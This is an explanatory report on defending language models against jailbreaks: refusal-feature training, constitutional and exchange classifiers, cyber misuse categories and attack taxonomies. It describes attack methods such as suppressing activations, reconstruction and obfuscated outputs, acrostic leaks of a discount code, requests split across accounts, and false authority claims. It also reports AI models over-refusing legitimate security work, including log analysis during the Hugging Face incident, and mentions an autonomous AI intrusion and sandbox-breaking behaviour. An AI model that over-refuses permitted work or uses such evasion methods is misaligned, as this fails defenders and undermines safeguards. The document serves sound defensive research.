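Each of these defences requires someone to have anticipated the class of technique, and even ASCoT's combinations start from known skills. If different jailbreaks have a similar effect inside the model, a developer could train against that effect without a list of techniques.

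Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, found such an effect in three small open models. They started from earlier research on the refusal feature, a direction in a model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. At each layer of the model, it is

r = average activation for harmful requests − average activation for harmless requests.

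Four different kinds of attack moved the activations of harmful requests roughly opposite to the model's harmfulness feature, so the model represented the requests as harmless. When the researchers reset that feature to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks largely stopped working.

Their training method, ReFAT, imitates this effect. It takes the activation h for a harmful request and removes the part that lies along r:

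h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. If h is (5, 2) and r̂ is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 2), so the number that signalled harm disappears and the other stays the same. ReFAT does this in a random share of the training examples and trains the model to refuse anyway, which forces it to rely on other signs of harm. It also trains on ordinary requests so that the model stays helpful.

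The method doesn't need any examples of jailbreaks, so every attack in the test was new to it.

| Model | Success of automatically rewritten prompts | Success of human-written jailbreaks | Harmless but risky-looking requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 29.9% → 11.5% | 7.1% → 5.5% | 97.2% → 97.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7% → 21.8% | 72.9% → 6.5% | 92.4% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 38.4% → 8.8% | 26.2% → 9.9% | 89.2% → 88.7% |

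The results in the last column may look better than they should, because the training data included 150 other examples from the same benchmark. However, ReFAT took about 1,700 times less computation than an older method that searches for new attacks during training, as measured by how often the model has to process an example.

Some attacks still worked when they got the model to respond in Italian or very informal English. Yu and colleagues had calculated the refusal feature from ordinary English instructions, and they suggest using a more varied set. Their results must also be reconciled with those of Kirch and colleagues, whose probes often failed on jailbreak methods that were not in their training data. Both sets of results can be right if jailbreaks suppress the refusal feature in different ways, or if some also do something else. AutoDAN's prompts still succeeded 28.5% of the time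 on Mistral after the training, so the refusal feature is probably not the whole explanation.

*Steering Beyond the Support*, a paper from the ICML 2026 conference, simulates a wider range of effects. It takes the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses and searches for changes to them that strongly alter the model's later behaviour, again without examples of jailbreaks. A small added network learns to push the altered activations back towards refusal and to leave those of harmless requests alone. The search then looks for changes that the network handles badly, and the cycle repeats. Attack success rates were mostly below 5% across three models and six families of attack.

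A third-party summary of *Steering Beyond the Support* reports that the protected models refused 16% to 23% of borderline harmless requests, though several rival defences led to more refusals. It also reports that one attack's success score on Mistral rose from about 7 to 16 out of 100 when the attacker knew about the defence and worked around it. The score was 63 on the unprotected model.

Attackers who can see a model's internals can also target whatever the defender measures. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes how researchers broke a detector that looked for two concepts in the activations, each at a single layer, and raised an alarm only if it found both, so an attacker had to suppress just one. The researchers' replacement compares 15 measurements from three layers with the normal patterns for harmful and harmless requests, so an attacker has to control more at once.

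Ciphers may be a weak point for this whole approach because, according to the summary of the ICML paper, they may produce activations that the paper's simulated changes can't reach. A decoder in front of the model would remove common ciphers before they affected the model's activations.

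## Would it be better to detect the harm and ignore the technique?

A jailbreak is useless to an attacker unless the model's answer contains harmful help. Instructions for making a nerve agent are equally dangerous whether the user got them with a story, a cipher or a false claim of authority. So a developer could ignore the technique and judge only the content of each reply, as the shoe shop's engineers do when they check for the discount code. The developer can list in advance what to withhold, even if attackers keep inventing new ways to ask for it.

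### From written rules to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's use of this approach. It starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. The published example, on chemical weapons, forbids help with obtaining, producing or weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and allows topics such as school chemistry, cooking and the safe storage of household products. The researchers consider the list of allowed topics essential for limiting false positives.

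A language model without safety training then writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers remove any refusals, create many variations of each example and add ordinary harmless messages. They train an input classifier and an output classifier on the result. After every token of an answer, the output classifier estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, about 1% had already revealed harmful information by the time the system stopped them.

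To cover a new kind of harm, the developer can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for an attack.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them actively participated, for an estimated 4,700 hours in total. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and none of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. A later version, trained to block help with chemical weapons, cut the attack success rate from 86% to below 5%. It refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the unprotected model and used 23.7% more compute. Sharma and colleagues tested this version only with a fixed collection of attacks, so the system with the low false-positive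 rate did not go through the thousands of hours of human testing.

The most successful participants either reworded a forbidden question until it sounded like ordinary science or got very long answers that happened to score well with the automatic grader. None of the top reports used many-shot jailbreaking or similar methods that leave the harmful aim visible. We would expect this if the classifiers respond to content. The attackers had to move towards the line between allowed and forbidden content, where the answers were also less useful.

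Even a leaky filter can protect against a long project. Sharma and colleagues imagine one with 50 steps and assume that a person completes a step 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Their best red-teamer got full answers to six of the ten questions. If the other four answers had half the detail, the chance of completing one step would be

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77,

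and the chance of completing all 50 would be 0.77⁵⁰, or about 1 in 500,000. Without the classifiers it would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 1 in 13. The calculation treats the steps as independent and allows no second tries, although real users can ask follow-up questions. It also has little bearing on misuse that needs only one good answer.

### Reading the answer together with the question

In later tests, Anthropic found two kinds of attack that beat this design. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a harmful request through a longer, harmless text and has the model reassemble it. In an output obfuscation attack, the model writes its answer in substitute words so that it looks harmless.

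A harmful answer may contain no recognisable harm if part of its meaning is in the question. Suppose a customer tells the shoe shop's bot that each colour stands for a character, then asks it to describe a row of boots. The reply "red, brown, brown, green, black, white" gives away the discount code only to someone who has the key, so the check on replies finds nothing.

The model needs the key too, so the key has to be somewhere in the text it reads. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This took about 50% more computing than the older pair of classifiers. To reduce the cost, they put a smaller classifier in front and sent only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. In the final version, a probe on the main model's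 own activations does the first check at almost no cost. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either does alone.

The researchers counted an attack as a serious success if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

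| System | Serious successes | Attempts | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In about 1,700 hours of testing the final system, nobody found a jailbreak that drew usefully detailed answers to all eight questions. The final system clearly uses less compute, but its gain in robustness is less certain because serious successes are so rare. If it were no stronger than the older pair, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one success in 198,000 attempts. Experts using automated tools outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version in the third row.

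Forcing attackers to use disguises also helps because disguises make the model's answers worse. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two disguises worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find others that weaken the answers less.

### Where the techniques come back

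Anthropic's constitution describes content and doesn't mention role-play or ciphers, but the training data are full of them. Sharma and colleagues vary their examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, and applying known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination. They then have a language model write further attacks from descriptions of known techniques. They also train the input classifier to block attempts to set up a coded way of talking, which is a defence against a technique.

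In their experiments, classifiers generally became more robust as the researchers trained them on more kinds of disguise. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found that reconstruction attacks often become detectable once the model begins to answer, because the reassembled text resembles ciphers that the classifier has learned to block.

The classifiers also recognise some disguises they have never seen. The 95% blocking rate comes from 5,681 attacks built with methods the researchers had left out of the training variations. So a developer probably doesn't need an example of every technique, but ignoring techniques would leave a classifier that recognises forbidden content mainly in its plainest form. Stacking several such filters does not remove the problem. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, defeated layered filters one at a time and succeeded 71% of the time where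 ordinary attacks had failed completely.

### Four categories of cyber use

Rules for cybersecurity are harder to write than rules for chemical weapons, because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
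| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

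Requests in the first category help attackers far more than defenders, though Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of these methods too. In the second category, an honest tester and a criminal may need the same answer, such as a proof of concept, a short program that demonstrates a flaw. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Amazon worried mainly about Fable 5's ability to write these programs, yet security teams often use them to understand and repair flaws.

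The boundary between the second and third categories moves as other models improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find it in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. Every scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak would get the lowest possible severity score. A developer that judges harm therefore has to keep updating its rules, as it would a list of techniques.

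The low-risk requests that Fable 5 blocks fall within Anthropic's safety margin, which was much wider at launch than for any earlier model. A wider margin catches more harmful requests that the classifier scores slightly too low. It also provides a buffer against what Anthropic calls minor jailbreaks, which get a request past the classifier but only unlock things that were probably safe anyway.

### What a wider margin costs

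In a hypothetical example, a developer receives a million requests a day, and 100 of them are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 90% of harmful requests and 0.1% of honest ones. With a wide margin, it blocks 99% of harmful requests and 2% of honest ones.

| Setting | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Honest requests blocked | Share of blocks that stop misuse |
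|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin | 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Wide margin | 99 | 1 | 20,000 | 0.5% |
| Better classifier | 99 | 1 | 3,000 | 3.2% |

The wide margin stops nine more harmful requests than the narrow one but blocks 19,000 more honest ones, or about 2,100 for each additional harmful request stopped. It is worthwhile only if one missed request does more damage than 2,100 mistaken blocks. That is easy to believe of a request that could help someone make a biological weapon, but not of a request to scan a public website. Even with the narrow margin, more than nine in ten blocks affect an honest user, because misuse is so rare. An attacker who adapts after each refusal will also get through more often than these fixed rates imply.

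The last row shows the effect of a classifier that distinguishes harmful from honest requests more accurately. Better rules and training data can reduce both kinds of error, while moving the threshold reduces one by increasing the other. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 then handed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model, the same reduction as between the second and third rows. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally reacts to harmful and dual-use research but gives no figure for missed attacks, so some of the improvement may have come from a narrower margin.

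The same uncertainty applies to Fable 5.2, which blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests. Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

### When defenders look like attackers

Even at launch, at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without switching to a weaker model, according to SecurityWeek. But sessions in a few professions can still be switched far more often than average. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

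*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refuse legitimate security requests. The 2,390 requests, all legitimate, came from students defending live computer systems against professional attackers in a competition. The models refused 12.2% of them, including 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off ways to break in) and 34.3% of requests about analysing malware. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

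The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were defenders or had permission, against 11.6% of requests without such a statement. When the researchers removed the statement from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%. They suspect that the models had learned to associate claims of permission with jailbreaks. If so, the extra refusals came from a crude defence against the false-authority technique, and judging content alone would have avoided them.

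The three models in the study date from 2024, and the researchers counted vague answers as refusals, so the rates may not apply to current systems. A more recent case suggests that the problem remains. In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Anthropic's categories class analysing logs and responding to a break-in as benign, so these blocks were mistakes by that standard.

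The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on their own servers. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* says the switch delayed the response. Hugging Face does not say by how much, but reports that AI still let it finish in hours what would usually take days. It also says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Talos recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse and keep a fallback model under their own control. Attackers can switch models too, so safeguards on commercial models may delay defenders more than attackers.

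No classifier can fully solve this from the text alone, because the same log could come from the victim of an attack or from a criminal who wants to improve one, so the developer needs to know who is asking. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces plans to expand a verification programme for security professionals. Moussouris objects, in her post for Luta Security, that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, including those that most need help.

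### Which misuse suits which approach?

Judging content works best for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The forbidden material is fairly specific, few honest users need it, and a single miss could be catastrophic, so blocking a wide range of related requests is easier to justify. Training the classifier on known techniques still helps it recognize disguised content. Even here, Anthropic blocks much legitimate professional biology. Making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

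The same approach also works for ransomware and other malware, though less well, because defenders study malicious code and testers imitate it. For authorised penetration tests and advanced vulnerability research, neither the content nor the technique is enough to decide whether the AI should help. Providers should therefore verify users before granting them access, and can then monitor for signs of misuse.

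When a user spreads the harm across innocent pieces, a content classifier can't detect it in any one piece, though it can supply the entries for an inventory like Isak and Dressman's.

Judging content works worst for fraud and political manipulation. A message from a fake bank can read exactly like one from a real bank, and a false headline looks like any other headline. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud that involves no malware. For fraud and political manipulation, the developer gains more by recognising how an operation works, for example by noticing the fixed batches of headlines that the man in Bangladesh requested.

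## What would a useful taxonomy of attacks on models need?

Judging content isn't enough for every kind of misuse, so developers also have to recognise attack methods. A taxonomy, or system of named categories, sets out which methods to record and when two attacks count as the same, so that different teams can label attacks and compare results. FAR.AI's 67 primitives and the seven families from the student challenge in Rome each served one study, but several organisations have published taxonomies for wider use.

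### What the existing taxonomies cover

MITRE, which maintains ATT&CK, has a similar catalogue called ATLAS for attacks on AI systems. It covers poisoning training data and stealing datasets as well as attacking chatbots. Jailbreaking is a single technique, numbered AML.T0054, and the July 2026 version of MITRE ATLAS (2026) has no sub-techniques for it. The entry's description lists nine common strategies, including role-play, fiction, gradual escalation and encoding, but none has its own number or rating.

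*Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering* (Parker, Simpson and Lu, 2025) argues that ATLAS is not detailed enough to guide defences against particular prompts. It presents a taxonomy, designed for the security company HiddenLayer, that could fit beneath ATLAS's entries on prompt injection. The taxonomy follows the pattern of tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), but replaces procedures with prompts. One of its techniques is refusal suppression, in which a prompt bans the words that a model would use to refuse. *Updating HiddenLayer's APE Taxonomy* (Lu, 2026) describes a large revision in June 2026 that replaced a flat list of nine attacker objectives with 22 objectives sorted by their effect on security.

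The *Jailbreak Taxonomy* from 0din, a bug bounty programme for AI models, builds on a study of people who red-team language models. In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted 272 studies into linked taxonomies of attacks, defences and model weaknesses. The broadest of these efforts is a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) released on November 9. It is meant to give standards writers a common language for attacks on machine learning, particularly on AI agents.

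| Taxonomy | Main purpose | What one entry describes | Levels and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Catalogue attacks on AI systems | A step in an attack | 16 tactics, with techniques and some sub-techniques; one technique for jailbreaks |
| Parker and colleagues (HiddenLayer) | Describe hostile prompts | A pattern in a prompt | Tactics, techniques and prompts, with 22 separate objectives |
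| 0din | Sort jailbreaks | Something a red-teamer does | Categories, strategies and techniques |
| Hong and colleagues | Compare research on attacks and defences | A mechanism in a published method | 22 kinds of attack in 7 groups, divided by the attacker's access to the model |
| NIST | Support standards and guidance | A class of attack on machine learning | A hierarchy based on the type of machine learning, the stage of attack and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge |

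### One attack under three taxonomies

Suppose a customer tells the shoe shop's bot that he is testing its filters and needs an example of what they should block. He asks for a short poem whose lines begin with the first three characters of the staff discount code. His sister then uses her own account to ask for the last three characters in the same way.

| Part of the attack | ATLAS | HiddenLayer | Hong and colleagues |
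|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to be testing the filters | LLM Jailbreak | Pretexting | Intent concealment |
| Code hidden in the first letters | LLM Jailbreak | Output encoding | Closest is obfuscation, which covers changes to the prompt |
| Request divided between two accounts | Establish Accounts covers only the accounts | Not visible in either prompt | Closest is decomposition, in which the model recombines the pieces |
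| Goal of getting the code | System prompt extraction or data leakage | System prompt exposure or secrets leakage | Outside the taxonomy of attacks |

The three taxonomies differ most in how they classify the poem. ATLAS has a separate entry for prompt obfuscation, but that entry covers hidden instructions, and the customer states his instructions openly and hides the answer. The goal is also ambiguous because the code is both a secret and part of the bot's instructions, so two careful analysts could choose different labels.

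None of the labels helps the shop's engineers much. PromptRiskDB's *LLM Jailbreak*, a third-party copy of an earlier version of the ATLAS entry, lists three mitigations: guardrails, guidelines for the model and training the model to behave safely. That advice applies equally to a false claim, a poem and a cipher. HiddenLayer's "pretexting" is more specific, and Lu's example is also a fake safety test. But an engineer who reads the label still has to work out that the shop should verify testers through a login, check the first letters of each line and look for accounts that ask for different parts of the same code.

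### How MITRE decides what counts as a technique

MITRE's published criteria for adding techniques to ATT&CK are a good starting point for classifying jailbreaks. According to Strom and colleagues, analysts consider what a behaviour achieves, how attackers carry it out, who uses it, what it requires, and how defenders could detect or prevent it. They can then create a technique, add a sub-technique or extend an existing entry. A behaviour probably belongs in an existing entry if neither how attackers carry it out nor how defenders deal with it is conceptually different.

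Strom and colleagues give two examples. In process injection, attackers hide their code inside a harmless program that is already running. MITRE lists this as a separate technique, with variations as sub-techniques, because many groups use it and its central step differs from that of related methods. In SQL injection, attackers enter database commands into a badly built web form. This is very common, but defenders detect and prevent the different versions in much the same way, so MITRE covers it within the broader technique of exploiting a public-facing application.

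When this rule is applied to jailbreaks, the results depend on how precisely someone describes the defences. If the only options are guardrails, guidelines and safety training, then role-play, ciphers and split tasks all have the same defences and belong in one entry, which is roughly what ATLAS has. If the options include decoders, staff logins and inventories of what each user has received, the three techniques need separate entries. A developer therefore has to specify the defences before this rule can produce a useful list of techniques.

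Some of MITRE's other criteria fit attacks on models less well. ATT&CK groups techniques by the attacker's immediate goal, which is often clear from an action on a network, such as copying stored passwords. But Lu points out that the same prompt can serve many goals and that the attacker's intent isn't directly visible.

ATT&CK also depends heavily on public reports of real attacks. Most published jailbreaks come from researchers, and developers hold most of the conversations that would show what misusers do. Strom and colleagues write that their method can still work in fields with little information about real attackers, but that the resulting model may contain many theoretical techniques and wouldn't qualify as an ATT&CK model.

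### What should one entry describe?

A taxonomy needs to state its unit of analysis. A user who reaches a forbidden answer in six gradual steps has sent six messages but used one technique, so if one company counts messages and another counts conversations, their figures can't be compared. Gradual escalation can't be recognised in a single message, so each entry should also state the smallest amount of activity in which the technique is visible: a message, a conversation, an account or a group of accounts.

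A useful taxonomy should classify attacks by how they get past a safeguard and record how the attacker found them in a separate field. Hong and colleagues combine the two in one taxonomy. Their categories include fictional framings and ciphers, but also the genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning that attackers use to search for prompts. A filter can't distinguish a role-play prompt written by a person from one written by a genetic algorithm. The search method still matters to a team that looks for automated searches in its traffic.

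A taxonomy must also separate technique from the attacker's goal and from the harm. If a false claim of permission is filed under "malware" when a hacker uses it and under "phishing" when a fraudster does, the developer splits its training examples of one technique between two categories. HiddenLayer's old list of objectives had a related problem because it included filter evasion, which is usually a step towards another goal. HiddenLayer's *About the APE Taxonomy* recommends that analysts first label what they can observe and infer the objective only when the context supports it.

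Developers still need to record the harm to decide how serious an attack is, and for cyberattacks they can use ATT&CK itself. Anthropic used ATT&CK to classify the activity of accounts that misused its models, and found 13,873 actions across 482 techniques. These classifications show what people did with the model's help, such as stealing passwords, but not how they got the model to help them. Someone who wants to know which pretexts work for which kinds of attack needs each case labeled with both the harm and the pretext.

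A taxonomy also needs rules for attacks that combine techniques. Hong and colleagues give each method every label that applies, because a single dominant label would hide the combination. Strom and colleagues do the same for network attacks, and warn analysts not to assume that an attacker used a technique without evidence. HiddenLayer removed Attack Concatenation, its standalone entry for combined attacks, in the June revision. Labelling the parts is usually enough, but it can hide the order in which the attacker applied them. If a user encodes a whole story, a defence has to decode it before anything can recognise the fiction, but if only one sentence is encoded, a filter can recognise the fiction first. A combination should get its own entry only when defences that stop the individual parts fail to stop them together.

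A useful taxonomy should be detailed enough that each entry needs only one defence. Otherwise a developer can mark an entry as covered when part of it is still undefended. ATLAS's entry for prompt obfuscation, for example, includes tiny text, text in the same colour as the background, instructions hidden in image files and encodings such as Base64. A Base64 decoder doesn't help against white text on a white page, so the two should be separate sub-techniques. Prompts in 20 languages, however, can share one entry if the same translation step handles them all. HiddenLayer applies a similar standard when it asks contributors for a distinct approach rather than a minor change in wording.

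### What does a defender need from each entry?

Each entry should list signs that a defender can observe and legitimate behaviour that produces the same signs. HiddenLayer deleted an entry called Zero-Shot Prompting because it was too broad and overlapped with ordinary prompting. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that harmless prompts can match their techniques and that malicious prompts may use no special technique. Network defenders have the same problem. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense plans to study what distinguishes employees who compress files for work from those who do so to steal data. Honest and dishonest users word claims of authority the same way, so the important sign of false authority may be that nothing outside the conversation confirms the claim.

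An entry should also distinguish evidence of real misuse from laboratory evidence. MITRE added a rating for this to ATLAS in September 2025. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. PromptRiskDB's copy of ATLAS lists jailbreaking as demonstrated, while the July 2026 version of ATLAS lists it as realized.

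That rating covers all nine strategies, so a developer can't tell which ones attackers have used in real attacks. Encoding is one of the nine, yet ATLAS's separate entry for prompt obfuscation is rated only as demonstrated. The four cases attached to the jailbreak entry in PromptRiskDB's copy don't resolve this, because they all describe work by security researchers. That work is mostly on instructions planted in web pages or files, whereas a misuse safeguard has to deal with the user's own requests. A useful entry would rate each technique separately and name the model, the date and the source. Developers change their models often, so a technique that worked in one incident may no longer work a month later.

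Links to specific defences make the labels useful to an engineer. The October 2026 release of MITRE's ATT&CK has 703 detection strategies for company networks, almost as many as its 706 techniques and sub-techniques. Jailbreaks have nothing comparable. MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, D3FEND, connects attacks to defences through the files, logins and other digital objects that both involve. Its *LLM Jailbreak* entry has no such objects yet, so D3FEND can't link it to any defences. Encoded text, saved notes and account records would be obvious objects to add.

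Those links should include test results, because a defence can turn a previously safe answer into a harmful one. Hong and colleagues found this when they tested nine defences on eleven models. They also found that results depended on the target model, the sample of requests and the automated judge, so they record each result with the model, attack, defence, dataset and judge that produced it. An entry that lists only "input filter" as its defence would leave out most of what a developer needs to know.

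The taxonomy also needs to cover methods outside the prompt. ATLAS has an advantage here because its jailbreak entry includes attackers who edit a model's weights or remove its safety mechanisms. Those attacks matter only for models that people can download. Hong and colleagues divide attacks first by the attacker's access, so a developer can skip those that don't apply to its model. The taxonomy should also have entries for splitting requests across accounts, using stolen API keys and placing standing authorisations in a model's memory, because real misusers rely on these methods and a defence that checks one prompt at a time will miss them.

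Here is how the shop might record false authority.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Technique | User claims a role or permission so that the bot will grant a request |
| Where it is visible | One message, or a saved note that the bot reads in later conversations |
| Signs | The request depends on the claim, and no login or other record supports it |
| Honest look-alikes | New employees who can't log in; testers the shop has hired |
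| Goal and harm | Recorded separately for each case |
| Evidence | Real misuse: hackers who claimed to own their targets. Laboratory: students in the Rome challenge who claimed to be administrators |
| Defence | Confirm the role through the shop's server |
| Known gap | Stolen or misused staff accounts |
| Version | 2.0, extended to include saved notes |

### Will two people choose the same label?

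If analysts label the same attack differently, a developer can't trust its counts or compare them with another company's. The usual check is to have two people label the same cases independently and calculate Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two analysts each label 10 of 100 conversations as false authority, and only 5 conversations get the label from both. The analysts agree on 90 conversations, because there are another 85 that neither labelled. But two people who each picked 10 conversations at random would agree on 82 on average (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is a poor basis for counting how often misusers rely on false authority.

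Low agreement can mean that the analysts need more training or that the definition is unclear. Examples near the boundary often help more than a longer definition. For false authority, an example might be a customer who says he works "in retail" without claiming to work for the shop. Automated labelling needs the same check. GPT-5 was poor at naming the techniques in the Rome conversations, so a developer should test a model on that task before letting it label millions of conversations.

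Each entry also needs a version number, because definitions will change. In ATT&CK, changing an entry's name or scope raises the first part of the number, such as from 1.0 to 2.0, while adding examples raises only the second. A test report can then state which definition it used. Otherwise, if a developer tested its defence before the shop's entry included saved notes, the test would seem to have covered them.

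A taxonomy should retire entries that are no longer useful without erasing them. MITRE distinguishes entries it has replaced with another from those it has dropped without a replacement. It keeps dropped entries in its data but hides them from the main site, and it sometimes brings one back. The October release restored a technique for delivering malicious phone apps that was last in use in version 11, nine versions earlier. Keeping old entries may matter even more for jailbreaks, because an old technique can work again on a new model. A technique that has stopped working on current models should stay in the taxonomy with a note of when and where it last worked.

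### Can categories overlap and still be useful?

One criticism of such a taxonomy is that its categories would be untidy. A fake safety test, for example, is a false claim of authority, a made-up scenario and arguably role-play. Tripwire, a security company, makes a similar criticism of ATT&CK, which lists some kinds of scripting under goals where it does not list the parent technique. The company recommends limiting what enters the framework, giving the content a more principled structure, or both. Strom and colleagues say their own process is as much an art as a science.

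Overlap between categories does little damage if analysts can give an attack several labels and nobody adds up the category counts as if they didn't overlap. It becomes a problem when two entries have the same signs and the same defence, because the developer then does the same work twice and may count one success as two. Requiring one defence per entry catches many of these cases. Some overlap will remain, but that is less of a problem for a developer than an attack that fits no category.

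### Does a taxonomy age too quickly?

AI systems change so fast that a list of attack techniques could be out of date before anyone has built defences against them. ATLAS had 66 techniques in September 2025 and 84 by November, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. By comparison, MITRE usually updates ATT&CK twice a year.

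These numbers measure additions, so they don't show that the old entries stopped being useful. Many of the new techniques concern AI agents, which gave attackers new things to target. HiddenLayer's June revision is better evidence on whether old entries remain useful. It added three techniques, removed four as standalone entries and made three others into subtypes or examples. Lu explains the removals and demotions mostly as corrections to the structure, because some entries were too broad and others fitted better under another technique. He doesn't give as a reason that attackers had stopped using them.

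The greater danger is that a new model ability makes a known technique much more effective, as happened with many-shot jailbreaking. Reviewing the affected entries whenever a model gains a new ability would help more than reviewing them on a fixed timetable. Every defence is likely to need such upkeep. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof in support of continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. The proof extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI.

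### Does a public list help attackers?

A well-organised list of techniques can save attackers research. Strom and colleagues recommend ATT&CK to red teams as a roadmap for finding actions that common defences may miss, and criminals can use it the same way. ATLAS has an entry for attackers who search published research on the weaknesses of AI models.

Most of the techniques are already public, though, and the misusers in Talos's logs succeeded with excuses that needed no research. A skilled attacker would gain from a list of techniques that a particular company can't yet stop, or from a prompt that works on its current model. A developer can publish its definitions and general defences while sharing working prompts and known gaps only with trusted partners. Outsiders can't check claims about coverage without the examples, but independent testers with confidential access could do some of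 that checking.

### Would learned clusters work better?

A more fundamental objection is that human categories of attack may not match what happens inside a model. Kang and colleagues found that jailbreaks with different labels often produced similar activations. A developer could organise its defence around clusters of similar activations without naming any techniques.

Hong and colleagues found further reason to distrust the labels, because the ranking of attack categories in their tests could reverse when they excluded a single method. In a hypothetical example, three methods in one category succeed 80%, 20% and 20% of the time. They average 40%, which beats a category of three methods that each succeed 30% of the time. Without the 80% method, the first category's average falls to 20% and the order reverses. A developer can therefore learn little from a category's label about how dangerous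 the next method in it will be.

So far, however, Kang and colleagues have found activations only slightly better than random choice for selecting training prompts. Clusters are also hard to share because another company's model has different activations. Cluster 14 in one model may have no equivalent in the other, and a new version of the same model may rearrange the clusters. An incident report has to describe an attack in words that the recipient can act on. Many methods that misusers rely on, such as stolen keys and extra accounts, leave no trace in the model's activations.

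Activation clusters can still help analysts check the human categories. If attacks under one label fall into two distant clusters and a defence stops the attacks in only one, the label probably needs to be split. If two labels share a cluster and the same defence stops both, analysts should consider merging them. In either case, they should base the decision on which attacks the defence stops, because activations can look similar for reasons unrelated to the technique.

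## How can a defender tell whether a technique is really covered?

A developer with a good taxonomy of attacker techniques can tick off each one that its safeguards stop. Network-security software companies already do this with ATT&CK, and many advertise the share of techniques they cover. Research on their detection rules shows that a technique can be ticked off even when it is barely covered.

### What a coverage figure counts

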